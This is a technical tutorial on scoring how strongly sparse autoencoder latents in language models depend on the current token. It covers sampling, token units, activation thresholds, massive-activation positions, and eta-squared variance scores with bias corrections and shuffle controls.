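# Measuring how much a sparse autoencoder latent depends on the current token

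## What it means for a latent to depend on the current token

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a language model. It rewrites each activation vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that have no obvious meaning individually, as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each unit of the dictionary is called a latent, or often a feature, and has an activation strength at every position in a text. Researchers look at where a latent is active, give it a name such as "medicine" or "backtracking", and may then use it to monitor or steer the model. But some latents respond to one particular word wherever it occurs (lexical), others to what the surrounding text is about (contextual), and many to a mixture of the two. Researchers have several scores for distinguishing these cases, and the same latent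 can look lexical on one score and contextual on another.

### From tokens to latents

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model still used in this kind of research, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and Google's Gemma 2B has about 256,000. A model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes the sequence of vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a running sum of these vectors and the layers' outputs. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position, so the residual stream at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

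Feed-forward layers and attention heads both add to the vector at each position. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately, while attention heads read the current position and all the preceding ones (*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026). Earlier tokens can therefore affect the vector at a later position only through attention, and later tokens cannot affect it. So the activation vector h depends on the current token, meaning the token at the position where h is read off, and the context, meaning all the tokens before it.

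The SAE works on h. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used an encoder, which computes the activation of each latent, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from those activations:

fᵢ(h) = ReLU(wᵢ · (h − b) + bᵢ)

ĥ = b + f₁(h) d₁ + f₂(h) d₂ + …

Here wᵢ is the encoder vector of latent i, dᵢ is its decoder direction, b and bᵢ are learned offsets, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. In effect, the encoder measures how far h points along wᵢ, and the latent is zero unless the result exceeds a threshold. Training pushes ĥ towards h and penalises the total activation, so that only a few latents are active at once. Bricken and colleagues applied this to the neurons inside a feed-forward layer, but the arithmetic is the same for the residual stream. Some newer designs fix the number of active latents directly. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond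 Token Scale*, allow an average of 128 active latents out of 65,536 for each vector of 4,096 numbers. Researchers call that average L0.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a standard SAE encodes each position without using the latents that were active at earlier positions. The SAE also doesn't receive the current token as a separate input, so token and context both reach the latent only through h. We can therefore write the latent's activation as a function f(token, context). A lexical latent's activation depends only on the token, and a contextual latent's only on the context. A word-in-context latent depends on both, firing on one word but only in some contexts.

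Bricken and colleagues found many latents of this mixed kind in a one-layer model, such as one for "the" in mathematical prose and one for "<" in HTML. In one of their dictionaries, over a hundred latents responded mainly to "the", each in different contexts. They also found that the mix changes with dictionary size. A small dictionary may have a single latent that fires on every word beginning with the token "P", while a larger one has many, each for "P" in a different setting. Whether a latent is lexical is therefore a property of that latent in that dictionary, and we can't infer from it how the model itself handles the word.

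Context includes position in the text as well as subject matter. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes latents that track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and these count as contextual. The same paper describes "alphabet" latents, which raise the probability of next tokens that share an initial letter. These latents relate to the predicted token, and their activation need not depend on the current one.

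### Three questions under one phrase

The current token predicts a latent's activation without the surrounding text if the latent has about the same activation on every occurrence of that token. This can be true of a latent that responds to a single word or of one that responds to all numerals.

We can also try to infer the token from the latent's activation. For the numeral latent, this works at best roughly, because hundreds of tokens could have activated it, even though the token completely determines the activation. Accurate prediction in one direction is therefore little evidence of accurate prediction in the other, and much of the disagreement between scores comes from this difference.

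Another question is whether the token is enough to make the latent fire without its context. The test is to run the model on the token alone, preceded only by the special marker that opens every sequence, and check whether the latent fires. This is an experiment on the model, whereas the other two questions concern statistics of a text sample, and the answers can differ. For example, a latent may fire every time on a word-piece that only occurs as the ending of one longer word. The token then predicts the activation perfectly, but the latent may not fire when the piece stands alone, because its activation also depends on the first half of the word.

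### Four example latents

A small artificial corpus illustrates the differences. It has 1,000 positions and ten distinct tokens, and each token occurs 100 times, half of them in medical text. Each of four latents has an activation of 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise. The "single word" latent fires on every occurrence of token 1, and the "word class" latent fires on every occurrence of tokens 1 to 5. The "word in context" latent fires on token 1 only in medical text. The "topic" latent fires on every token in medical text.

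| Latent | Token 1, medical (50 positions) | Token 1, other (50) | Tokens 2–5, medical (200) | Tokens 2–5, other (200) | Tokens 6–10, medical (250) | Tokens 6–10, other (250) | Active positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single word | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Word class | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Word in context | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Topic | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 500 |

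For the single-word latent, the token and the activation determine each other. The token also determines the word-class latent's activation, but knowing that activation still leaves five candidate tokens. The word-in-context latent fires only on token 1, and on half of that token's occurrences. The topic latent's activation is independent of the token. It is active exactly as often as the word-class latent, so firing frequency would not distinguish the two.

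The table cannot show whether the token alone is enough to activate a latent, because every position in the corpus has some context. The two lexical latents would probably fire on a token with no context, and the topic latent would probably stay off. The word-in-context latent might or might not fire, because token 1 alone has nothing around it to mark the text as medical or non-medical.

All four have rough counterparts in real dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues report both single-token and word-in-context latents, and *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* describes latents tied to part of speech and others that stay active over whole chunks of text with a common theme. Real latents are messier, because their activations vary in strength and different topics use different words. A pure topic latent for medicine would be active on "patient" far more often than on "goalkeeper", so the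 token would give some information about whether the latent is active. The artificial corpus is balanced to prevent this effect.

### When a concept label hides a word

A latent named after a concept may only detect a word associated with it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined latents that are much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text, which is the usual way of finding "reasoning" latents. Inserting a few associated tokens, such as "wait", into text with no reasoning activated many of them. Wang and colleagues give two example sentences. In the first, a traveller finds the route blocked and proposes to try another, which is backtracking even though the word "wait" doesn't appear. The second asks somebody to wait by the entrance, which involves no backtracking. A latent for backtracking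 should fire only on the first. The difference also matters for steering, because turning up a "wait" latent may only make the model write "wait" more often.

Ma and colleagues suggest why an SAE might represent a cue word rather than the reasoning that accompanies it. They model an activation on reasoning text as h = a·v₁ + b·g, where v₁ is a fixed direction for the cue word and g is a random vector spread over k − 1 other directions, representing the different ways to phrase the same reasoning. Even when the dictionary contains every one of these directions, a penalty of λ on total activation shrinks each coefficient by λ/2 and sets any smaller than that to zero. Let a = b = 1, λ = 0.2 and k − 1 = 900. The cue's coefficient shrinks from 1 to 0.9. The reasoning part is equally large overall, but it is spread over 900 coefficients with a typical size of about 0.03, so nearly all of them fall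 below the threshold of 0.1 and become zero. The model is deliberately simplified. It takes the dictionary as given and assumes that reasoning has no compact direction of its own, which is the point in dispute. Still, it shows how a sparse code can keep the cue and lose the reasoning even when the dictionary is complete.

Latent 5132 in a public SAE for GPT-2 has an automatic label about intensifying adjectives and adverbs, but the label is clearly wrong. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) found that the latent is "sense-blind" for 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", meaning that it responds about equally to two meanings of the same word. They conclude that it encodes word form. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the latent is active on 47.5% of all inputs, and a latent that fires that widely may not depend on either the word or its meaning.

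### How close an activation stays to its last token

Another, more general reason to expect lexical latents is that a token's residual-stream vector tends to point in a similar direction with or without the preceding text. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) compared the vector at the last position of a full prompt with the vector from the same layer for the same token preceded only by the opening marker. In their post of the same name, they report using about 38,000 prompts of 128 tokens. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was high in every model they tried and at every depth, including late layers.

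High cosine similarity can be weak evidence, because activation vectors from one layer tend to share a large common component whatever the text. Dooms and Wilhelm therefore added a control, the similarity to the prompt's first token, and a ranking test, whose results are harder to attribute to that shared component. For each prompt, they searched the whole vocabulary for the token whose stand-alone vector came closest. In more than 20% of cases, across all layers and models, the closest match was the prompt's own last token or a variant differing only in capitals or spaces. A random guess for Gemma 2B would be right about once in 256,000 tries. In GPT-2 small, the exact last token was the closest match for 77% of prompts at layer 5 and 35% at layer 10.

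Other measurements also show that the token's share shrinks with depth. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) split the activations of GPT-2 Medium into the token's embedding and everything added since. The embedding's length stays at about 3.1, while the length of the rest grows from 6.3 at layer 1 to 9.7 at layer 23. This mostly doesn't contradict Dooms and Wilhelm, because the added part, which Balogh calls "contextual", includes whatever the feed-forward layers compute from the token itself, and they do this even for a token that stands alone. The raw embedding's share can therefore shrink while the activations still contain a processed version of the token.

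In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) study the role of context by subtracting the average activation and measuring how similar a layer's vectors are at two positions in the same text, as a function of the distance between them. In Gemma 2 9B, this similarity decays more slowly at deeper layers, which means that these layers carry more content that lasts beyond a single token. SAE latents also stay active over longer stretches of text in deeper layers, and removing these persistent latents lowers the similarity.

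Both findings can be true of the same vector. A cosine similarity of 0.9 leaves 19% of the squared length unaccounted for. A latent reads only one direction, so everything it responds to may lie in that remainder. Dooms and Wilhelm warn that the last few tokens approximate the vector well without preserving the model's predictions. Their result makes lexical latents likely, because an SAE reduces its error most by covering the largest component first, but the result doesn't show which latents are lexical.

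### The families of score

To study how much latents depend on the current token, researchers score them one at a time or change how the dictionary is trained. The methods fall into five families. Variance explained by token identity is the share of a latent's activation variance that remains after replacing each activation with the latent's mean for that token. Token entropy and related concentration measures describe how widely a latent's activation, often only the strongest part, is spread over different tokens. Same-word comparisons keep the word fixed and vary its context or meaning, as with the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money. Isolation and injection tests run a token without its context, or move it into unrelated text, and check whether the latent still fires. Lookup tables hold a learned vector for each vocabulary item, and the SAE adds the current token's vector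 to its reconstruction so that the latents have to encode less information about the token itself.

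## Choosing the text sample, the token units and the activation threshold

All of these scores start from a list of text positions, with the token and the latent's activation at each one. A researcher must first decide which texts and positions to include, which tokens count as the same, and how strong an activation must be to count as firing. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) compared automatic descriptions of latents on four text corpora and concluded that pipeline choices dominate the variance in the descriptions' scores. Such choices could affect scores of token dependence in the same way.

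### Which positions to include

The safest choice is to include every position, whether or not the latent fires there. Keeping only active positions saves storage, since most latents are off almost everywhere, but it discards the positions where a word appears but the latent does not fire. In the artificial corpus, only the 50 inactive positions with token 1 distinguish the word-in-context latent from the single-word latent.

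Many studies go further and keep only the strongest activations. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compute token entropy from the top-activating examples that they also use to write descriptions. This takes little compute and shows what the latent responds to most strongly, but it can leave out most of the positions where the latent fires. Suppose a latent fires with strength 10 on 100 occurrences of "wait" and strength 1 on 900 positions spread evenly over 90 other tokens. The top 100 positions all contain "wait", so the token entropy is 0 bits and the latent looks purely lexical. When all active positions are included and weighted by activation, "wait" accounts for only 53% of the total activation and the entropy is 4.1 bits.

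*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar effect in written descriptions of latents. Descriptions based on the top examples were more specific but missed more of the weaker activations. The paper therefore scores each latent on 10 examples from each tenth of its activation distribution, plus 100 positions where it is inactive. This sample covers the whole activation range, but half of its positions are active even if the latent fires only once in a thousand tokens, so a variance computed from it needs reweighting. The 100 inactive positions will also rarely include the word in question, with a chance of about 1% for a word that occurs once in 10,000 tokens.

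The highest activations can be outliers, so *FADE* (2025) draws its examples at random from the top 1,000 instead of taking the highest few. Sampling rules can also remove latents altogether. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) discards any latent with no activation above 0.000001 outside the top k positions, because it needs examples from those other positions. This could easily exclude latents for rare words, which would make the dictionary look less lexical.

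### Which tokens count as the same

Tokenizers usually assign separate IDs to "bank", " bank" with a leading space, "Bank" and " Bank". If a latent's activation is divided equally among these four tokens, the token entropy is −4 × ¼ × log₂(¼) = 2 bits. Merging them into one unit reduces the entropy to 0. A reader who saw only the 2-bit figure might conclude that the latent responds to several words.

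Heap and colleagues use raw token IDs, which are easy to reproduce and match what the model receives. Stripping spaces and ignoring case, as Dooms and Wilhelm did in their nearest-token test, would merge all four variants of "bank". Stemming would also merge "bank" with "banks" and "banking". More aggressive merging increases the risk of joining different words, such as "Polish" and "polish" or "US" and "us".

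Merging can lower token entropy but never raise it, so it can make a latent look more lexical. It can also reduce the variance explained by token identity, which it never increases either, and this makes the latent look less lexical. For example, suppose a latent fires only on " Bank", in a sample of 1,000 positions where each of the four variants occurs 25 times. Raw token IDs explain 100% of its variance. After merging, the latent fires on a quarter of the occurrences of one unit, and the explained share falls to 23%, while the entropy stays at 0. A large gap between raw and merged results therefore usually means that the latent distinguishes spelling variants or that its activation is spread over them.

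### Words that span several tokens

When the tokenizer splits a word into pieces, researchers who work with whole words need to choose where to read the SAE. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, read it at the leftmost piece, reasoning that the word's identity first becomes available to the model there. They decided against averaging over the pieces because the later ones might dilute the activations that carry the part of speech. Ait Hou and Hwa read the last piece.

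Dependence on a word is better measured at the word's last piece than at its first. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Pierre" into "Pier" and "re". At "Pier", the word could still be "Pier", "Pierre" or "Pierce", but by "re" the model has processed the whole name. The end of an English word also often indicates its part of speech, as "-ly" does. However, "re" ends many other words too, so a mean over all its occurrences would mix them. Reading the activation at the last piece and labelling it with the whole word avoids this.

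This changes what the score measures, because the earlier pieces of the word now count as part of the unit and not as context. A latent that fires on "re" only after "Pier" depends on context if the unit is the token, but is lexical if the unit is the whole word. Repeating the measurement on single-token words shows how much of a result comes from this choice. If latents for long or rare words seem to be missing, it may be because activations were taken from the first token of each word.

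### How many occurrences a token needs

If a token occurs only once in the sample, its mean activation equals its only activation, so token identity appears to predict that activation perfectly. Rare tokens therefore inflate the variance explained by token identity. Ait Hou and Hwa require at least five sentences for each meaning of a word. A stricter minimum makes the means more reliable but removes rare words, which matters because large dictionaries contain many latents for specific tokens.

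Enlarging the text sample adds occurrences of rare tokens only slowly. An average of 20 occurrences per token in Gemma 2B's vocabulary would take about 5 million positions, and most tokens would still have fewer than 20 because common ones take up so much of the text. Each token's occurrences should also come from several documents. If all 20 occurrences of a surname come from one article, they share a topic, so we can't tell whether the latent responds to the name or the topic.

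It's useful to record what share of each latent's total activation falls on the removed tokens. If the minimum removes 80% of the activation, the score describes only a small, unrepresentative part of the latent, and reporting "not enough data" is more accurate than reporting a number.

### How strong an activation has to be

In the encoder formula, the activation before the cutoff equals the length of wᵢ times the length of h − b times the cosine of the angle between them, plus an offset. A weak activation therefore usually means the input points only slightly along the encoder vector. Dooms and Wilhelm plotted this relationship for a GPT-2 small dictionary and concluded that weakly active latents probably haven't detected anything, so they recommend a minimum activation threshold.

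The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is limited. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) explains that encoder vectors must be nearly perpendicular to typical activations, because otherwise the latents would fire too often. A low cosine between the two is therefore normal and doesn't show that a weak activation is noise. Weak activations may reflect a faint version of the same concept or a different, broader pattern, and we have to read the texts to find out.

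A fixed threshold also doesn't transfer between models. Dooms and Wilhelm call an activation above 5 strong in one of their GPT-2 analyses. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* counts a latent as active if its maximum activation exceeds 0.1 in Pythia-160M, but uses 100 for Apertus-8B. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) reports a median activation of 518 among active latents in one layer of Gemma-3-27B, where a threshold of 5 would filter out very little.

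The choice of activation threshold also depends on the SAE's design. That Gemma dictionary uses JumpReLU, in which each latent has its own learned threshold and outputs zero below it. The median active latent was at 1.67 times its threshold, and only 11.6% were within 10% of it, so "non-zero" is already a meaningful criterion for such a dictionary. A TopK dictionary keeps only the k largest activations at each position. A latent can be off because others were stronger, so the same word may seem to activate it in one text and not in another.

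For dictionaries without a built-in threshold, a cutoff relative to each latent's own range, such as 10% of its 99th-percentile active value, makes latents easier to compare. Activations below the cutoff should be set to zero rather than removed from the sample, because those positions are still evidence about the words that occur there. Computing the score at several cutoffs also helps. For the "wait" latent above, entropy drops from 4.1 bits to 0 once the cutoff passes 1, which shows that only its strong activations are lexical.

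### Positions with extreme norms

At a few positions, the residual stream contains "massive activations", which *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes as typically fewer than ten values, a few orders of magnitude larger than the rest. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), they appear at the first position in nearly every model tested, whichever token is there. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention layer applies the same linear transformation to it in every prompt. This turns its vector towards a direction that a feed-forward layer then amplifies. Periods and newlines can produce massive activations in a similar way.

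To see how much these positions matter, Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the share of activation variance along a single direction, the first principal component. They then recomputed it without the first position, and again without special tokens such as the opening marker. The results for texts of up to 128 tokens are:

| Model | All positions | Without the first | Without the first or special tokens |
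|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, marker added | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no marker | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, marker added | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |

Dropping the first position is enough for GPT-2, and for Llama when the text starts with a marker. It does little for Pythia or Qwen, so a cutoff on the norm (the length of the activation vector) is a better general rule. For Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm. At layers 7 and 18, all three removed about 0.8% of positions and reduced the dominant share from over 99% to below 3%. At layer 30, the highest cutoff removed nothing, but 10 times the median worked. Some models hardly need the exclusion. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a largest value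 of 17,536, at the first token, in a standard Qwen-1B and 378 in a version with a modified "gated" attention layer.

These positions alone can determine a latent's score. For example, a latent might have an activation of 3,000 at the first of every 128 positions and 10 on a word that makes up 1% of the text. The first positions then contribute about 70,000 times as much variance as the word. If every text starts with the same marker, token identity explains nearly all of the variance and the latent looks lexical. The same latent looks contextual if the texts start mid-sentence with arbitrary words, because token identity then explains very little of the variance. A cutoff at 10% of the maximum would be 300, which would discard all of the activations on the word.

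Massive-activation tokens also affect other latents. In three of the models Delisle and Tan studied, a TopK dictionary that allowed 64 active latents used about 63 of them for the dominant direction at these tokens, leaving almost no room for a latent tied to the token itself. Some public dictionaries, such as Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for Qwen models, were trained without such positions. At layer 7, Qwen Scope's reconstruction error over all positions is larger than the error from always predicting the mean. It is therefore best to exclude from the measurement any positions that the SAE's developers excluded from training.

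### Dead and very dense latents

A dead latent never fires, or almost never, and has no meaningful score, but it is hard to distinguish from a rare one. Delisle and Tan set their cutoff at a firing rate of one in a thousand (a counting error made it about 0.94 in a thousand). This suits their GPT-2 dictionary of 3,072 latents, where the average rate is about 2%. But in a dictionary of 131,072 latents with 32 active at a time, fewer than a quarter can fire more often than once in a thousand positions, so the same cutoff would exclude the rest, including most latents for uncommon words. It is safer to require a minimum number of active positions, in a sample large enough for rare latents to reach it, than a minimum rate.

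Dooms and Wilhelm found another way to detect dead latents. They initialise each latent's encoder and decoder directions to be identical, and latents whose two directions are still very similar after training almost never activate above 3. This works only for dictionaries initialised this way. Researchers should report how many latents they exclude, whichever detection method they use, because the number varies widely. To get about 250 active latents, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* sampled 300 from the Pythia dictionary and 2,000 from the Apertus one.

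At the other extreme, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* calls a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. When the directions these latents cover were removed and a new SAE was trained on what was left, hardly any dense latents appeared. This suggests that dense latents reflect something in the model and not a training fault, so excluding them would bias the results. However, many come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, and each pair seems to represent a single signed variable. Such a pair can be scored as one variable by using the difference between the two activations.

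Any summary should also report dense latents separately. In an extreme case from *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, about 2.5% of latents accounted for nearly all the activation in the dictionary, so an average weighted by activation would describe little besides those latents.

### A specification for a repeatable measurement

The numbers below are reasonable starting values, not established standards.

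| Item | Starting value | Report as well |
|---|---|---|
| Model and SAE | Exact release, layer and dictionary size | SAE type, L0, positions excluded in training |
| Text | At least 10 million positions from mixed sources | Corpus, text length, opening marker or none, random seed |
| Positions | All; for concentration scores, all active ones | The same score on the top 100 |
| Token units | Raw token IDs | The score after stripping spaces and lowercasing |
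| Split words | Last piece, labelled with the whole word | The score on single-token words |
| Minimum occurrences | 20 per token, in at least 5 documents | Share of each latent's activation removed |
| Threshold | Non-zero for JumpReLU; otherwise 10% of the latent's 99th-percentile active value | Scores at half and double the cutoff |
| Excluded positions | First position, special tokens, padding, norms above 10 times the median | Share of positions removed |
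| Rare latents | "Not enough data" below 50 active positions | Number of latents affected |
| Dense latents | Separate group above a 10% firing rate | Opposite pairs, scored jointly |

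## Measuring the variance that token identity explains

For each token, we predict that the latent's activation will be its mean over all occurrences of that token. To score how well the current token predicts the activation, we compare the error of these predictions with the error from always predicting the latent's overall mean. The score is 0 if knowing the token doesn't help and 1 if the token determines the activation.

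### Deriving the score

Let aₙ be the activation at position n and m the mean over all N positions. Let t be the token at position n and mₜ the mean activation on that token. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability, splits the squared deviations into two parts:

Σ (aₙ − m)² = Σ (mₜ − m)² + Σ (aₙ − mₜ)²

total = between tokens + within tokens

All three sums run over positions. To derive the identity, write aₙ − m as (aₙ − mₜ) + (mₜ − m) and square it. The cross term disappears because the deviations aₙ − mₜ add up to zero for each token. The score is then

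score = between / total = 1 − within / total

The right-hand form is the R² of predicting each activation from its token's mean. Statisticians call it eta squared (η²). No other function of the token has a smaller squared error on the same sample, so this is the highest R² that any prediction from the token alone can reach on that sample.

Variance within a token is easier to interpret than variance between tokens. A latent's activation depends only on the token and its context, so any differences across occurrences of the same token must come from context. Differences between tokens can come from the tokens themselves, but also from the different contexts in which they occur.

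The computation needs only one pass through the text:

1. Count the occurrences nₜ of each token. These counts are the same for every latent.
2. For each latent, add up its activations on each token to get Sₜ, and add up its squared activations over all positions to get Q.
3. Compute m = ΣSₜ / N and total = Q − N·m².
4. Compute between = Σ(Sₜ² / nₜ) − N·m², summing over tokens.
5. Divide between by total. If total is zero, the latent has no score.

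Inactive positions add nothing to Sₜ or Q, so the active positions and the token counts for the whole sample are enough to compute the exact score over all positions. Storing only these takes up much less space than storing every position.

### Scores for the four example latents

The table gives the variances per position in the artificial corpus, where each token makes up a tenth of the text.

| Latent | Overall mean | Token means | Between-token variance | Total variance | Score |
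|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single word | 0.10 | 1 on token 1, 0 elsewhere | 0.0900 | 0.0900 | 1 |
| Word class | 0.50 | 1 on tokens 1–5, 0 elsewhere | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 1 |
| Word in context | 0.05 | 0.5 on token 1, 0 elsewhere | 0.0225 | 0.0475 | 0.47 |
| Topic | 0.50 | 0.5 on every token | 0 | 0.2500 | 0 |

Both lexical latents score 1, so the score doesn't distinguish a latent for one word from a latent for a class of words. Token entropy does, which is one reason the two scores can disagree.

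The 0.47 follows from a general formula. Suppose a latent fires with strength 1 on a single token that makes up a share q of the text, and only on a share r of that token's occurrences. Its overall mean is qr, so its total variance is qr(1 − qr). Its mean on the token is r and its mean elsewhere is 0, which makes the between-token variance qr² − (qr)², or qr²(1 − q). Dividing the two gives

score = r(1 − q) / (1 − qr)

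With q = 0.1 and r = 0.5, this is 0.45 / 0.95 = 0.47. For a rare token, q is close to zero, so the score is close to r. A latent that fires on 30% of the occurrences of a rare surname therefore scores about 0.3.

Real activations also vary in strength. Let c be the standard deviation of the active strengths divided by their mean. The formula becomes r(1 − q) / (1 + c² − qr), or about r / (1 + c²) for a rare token. A latent that fires on every occurrence of a rare token with c = 1 therefore scores 0.5, the same as one that fires with constant strength on half of the occurrences. To distinguish the two, we can set every active value to 1 and recompute the score. The first latent then scores 1, while the second still scores 0.5.

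Squaring also gives strong activations much more weight than weak ones. The "wait" latent from the previous section was ten times as strong on "wait" as on the 90 other tokens that activated it. If it fires on every "wait" and on 1% of the occurrences of the other tokens, it scores 0.92, even though "wait" accounts for only 53% of its total activation.

### How the corpus changes the score

The word-in-context latent scores 0.47 because half of token 1's occurrences are in medical text. If 90% of them were, r would be 0.9 and the score would rise to 0.81 / 0.91 = 0.89. In a purely medical corpus, the score would be 1. The latent and the model are the same in all three cases, so the score depends on the corpus as well as the latent.

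A topic latent can also score highly. Suppose half of the text is medical, as before, but five of the ten tokens now occur in medical text 90% of the time and the other five 10% of the time. The topic latent still fires throughout the medical text, whatever the current token is. Its token means are now 0.9 for the first five tokens and 0.1 for the others, so its between-token variance is 0.16. Its total variance is 0.25, so it scores 0.64. Because topics differ in vocabulary, a moderately high score on ordinary text is weak evidence that a latent is lexical.

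A low score is easier to interpret than a high one, as long as the sample is large and varied. It means the latent's activation differs a lot between occurrences of the same token, and only the context can cause that.

Sampling equal numbers of active and inactive positions also distorts the score. For the word-in-context latent, such a sample might have all 50 active positions and 50 of the 950 inactive ones. Only two or three of those 50 inactive positions would be token 1, so nearly all the sampled occurrences of token 1 would be active, and the score would be about 0.90 instead of 0.47. Weighting each inactive position by 19 restores the original proportions and removes this error on average.

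### Correcting the upward bias

Even a latent that has nothing to do with the token scores above zero, because each token's mean includes the very activations it then predicts. Shuffling the token labels at random shows how large this bias is. After shuffling, a token with nₜ occurrences has a random sample of nₜ of the latent's activations. Let V be the total divided by N − 1. The mean of such a sample has a variance of (V / nₜ)(1 − nₜ / N), so the token contributes V(1 − nₜ / N) to the between-token sum on average. Adding this up over G different tokens gives V(G − 1), and dividing by the total gives

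average score of an unrelated latent = (G − 1) / (N − 1)

This holds for any distribution of activations or token frequencies. The average is about 0.10 with 20,000 token types and 200,000 positions, and 0.005 with 50,000 types and 10 million positions. Requiring each token to occur at least 20 times keeps the average below 0.05 in any sample.

The error in an individual latent's score can be much larger than the average bias. A latent that fires at a single position scores about 1 / nₜ, which is 1 if the token there occurs only once and nearly 0 if the token is "the". The measurement therefore needs a minimum number of active positions per latent, even when the average bias is small.

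The cheapest remedy is a corrected estimator called omega squared:

ω² = (between − (G − 1)·E) / (total + E), where E = within / (N − G)

In the sample with 20,000 types and 200,000 positions, ω² turns a raw score of 0.10 into 0 and a raw score of 0.50 into 0.44. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, a guide for experimental researchers, describes ω² as "at best a less biased estimate" and its difference from η² as typically small. That description is reasonable for an experiment with a few groups and many observations in each, but here there are thousands of groups, many with few observations.

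Another remedy is to shuffle the labels many times and compare the real score with the shuffled scores. This also shows how much chance scores vary for a particular latent, which ω² does not. Neuroscientists use both methods to measure how much of the variation in a neuron's firing rate a task variable explains. *Reversed functional gradient in primate prefrontal cortex* computes ω² and compares the population average with the averages from 10,000 shuffles of the condition labels.

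Held-out prediction is the most direct check. We compute the token means on one half of the documents and use them to predict activations in the other half. The split should be by document, because otherwise a surname from a single article could appear in both halves. The held-out score is biased downwards because the means from the first half are noisy. With 20,000 types and 200,000 positions in each half, a latent unrelated to the current token would score about −0.10. Pulling the means of rare tokens towards the overall mean reduces this bias. If the raw and held-out scores are close, neither score's bias matters much.

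### Neighbouring positions are not independent

Shuffling and ω² both treat positions as independent, but nearby positions in a text share a topic and often vocabulary. Proteins have a similar dependence between positions, and *ENSEMBITS* (2026) shows how much it matters there. The method gives each residue (an amino-acid unit in the protein chain) a code that describes how the surrounding backbone moves. The paper then computes the same η² for how well the code predicts the size of the residue's own motion, using 308,240 residues and 1,796 codes.

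| Estimate | Value |
|---|---|
| Raw score (η²) | 0.393 |
| Corrected score (ω²) | 0.389 |
| Held-out R² | 0.308 |
| Average after shuffling all codes | 0.006 |
| Average after rotating the codes within each protein | 0.044 |

The shuffled average matches the formula, which also gives 1,795 / 308,239 = 0.006. Rotation shifts each protein's sequence of codes by a random offset. This breaks the match between code and motion but preserves the protein's mix of codes and the similarity of neighbouring residues. The resulting chance level is about seven times higher than the shuffled average. The held-out score is also well below ω², probably because the ω² correction assumes independence.

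The same rotation works on text if we shift the tokens within each document and leave the activations in place. Suppose the topic latent that scored 0.64 is active at every position of every medical document and nowhere else. Rotation leaves its score at exactly 0.64, because every token stays in the same document. So the whole score comes from differences in vocabulary between documents. For a latent that fires on one uncommon word, rotation moves the word away from the active positions, and the score drops towards zero. The difference between the real and rotated scores is better evidence of a lexical latent than the real score alone.

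Rotation is less useful if the topic changes within a document or a word occurs many times in a few documents. *ENSEMBITS* has another check that carries over to text, grouping the same positions by something other than the token. Grouping residues by protein length explains only 5.4% of the variance in motion, and grouping them by position along the chain explains 2.0%. For a latent, the equivalent would be to group positions by the source of the text and by distance from the start of the text. A latent whose activation is almost as predictable from the source as from the token is probably not lexical.

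### All positions or only active ones

Computing the score only at positions where the latent fires measures how well the token predicts the latent's strength once it is active, not whether the latent fires. This version is undefined for all four example latents because their active strength is always 1, which leaves no variance to explain.

The two versions can give opposite results when activation strengths vary. For example, suppose one latent fires on every occurrence of one rare word, with strengths that depend on context and have a standard deviation of half their mean (c = 0.5). A second latent tracks a topic and fires throughout the medical half of a balanced corpus, with strength 3 on half of the tokens there and strength 1 on the rest.

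| Latent | Score over all positions | Score over active positions |
|---|---|---|
| One word, strength depends on context | 0.80 | 0 |
| Medical text, strength depends on the word | 0.17 | 1 |

Over active positions, the one-word latent scores 0 because only one token is left, with no others to differ from. The topic latent scores 1 because the word fully determines the latent's strength within medical text. Over all positions, the topic latent's mean for each token is only half of its active strength, and most of the variance comes from the difference between medical and other text.

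The active-only score is therefore a useful supplement to the all-position score, but not a replacement for it. A latent that scores low over all positions but high over active ones probably detects a context and responds more strongly to some words within it.

### Earlier uses on neurons

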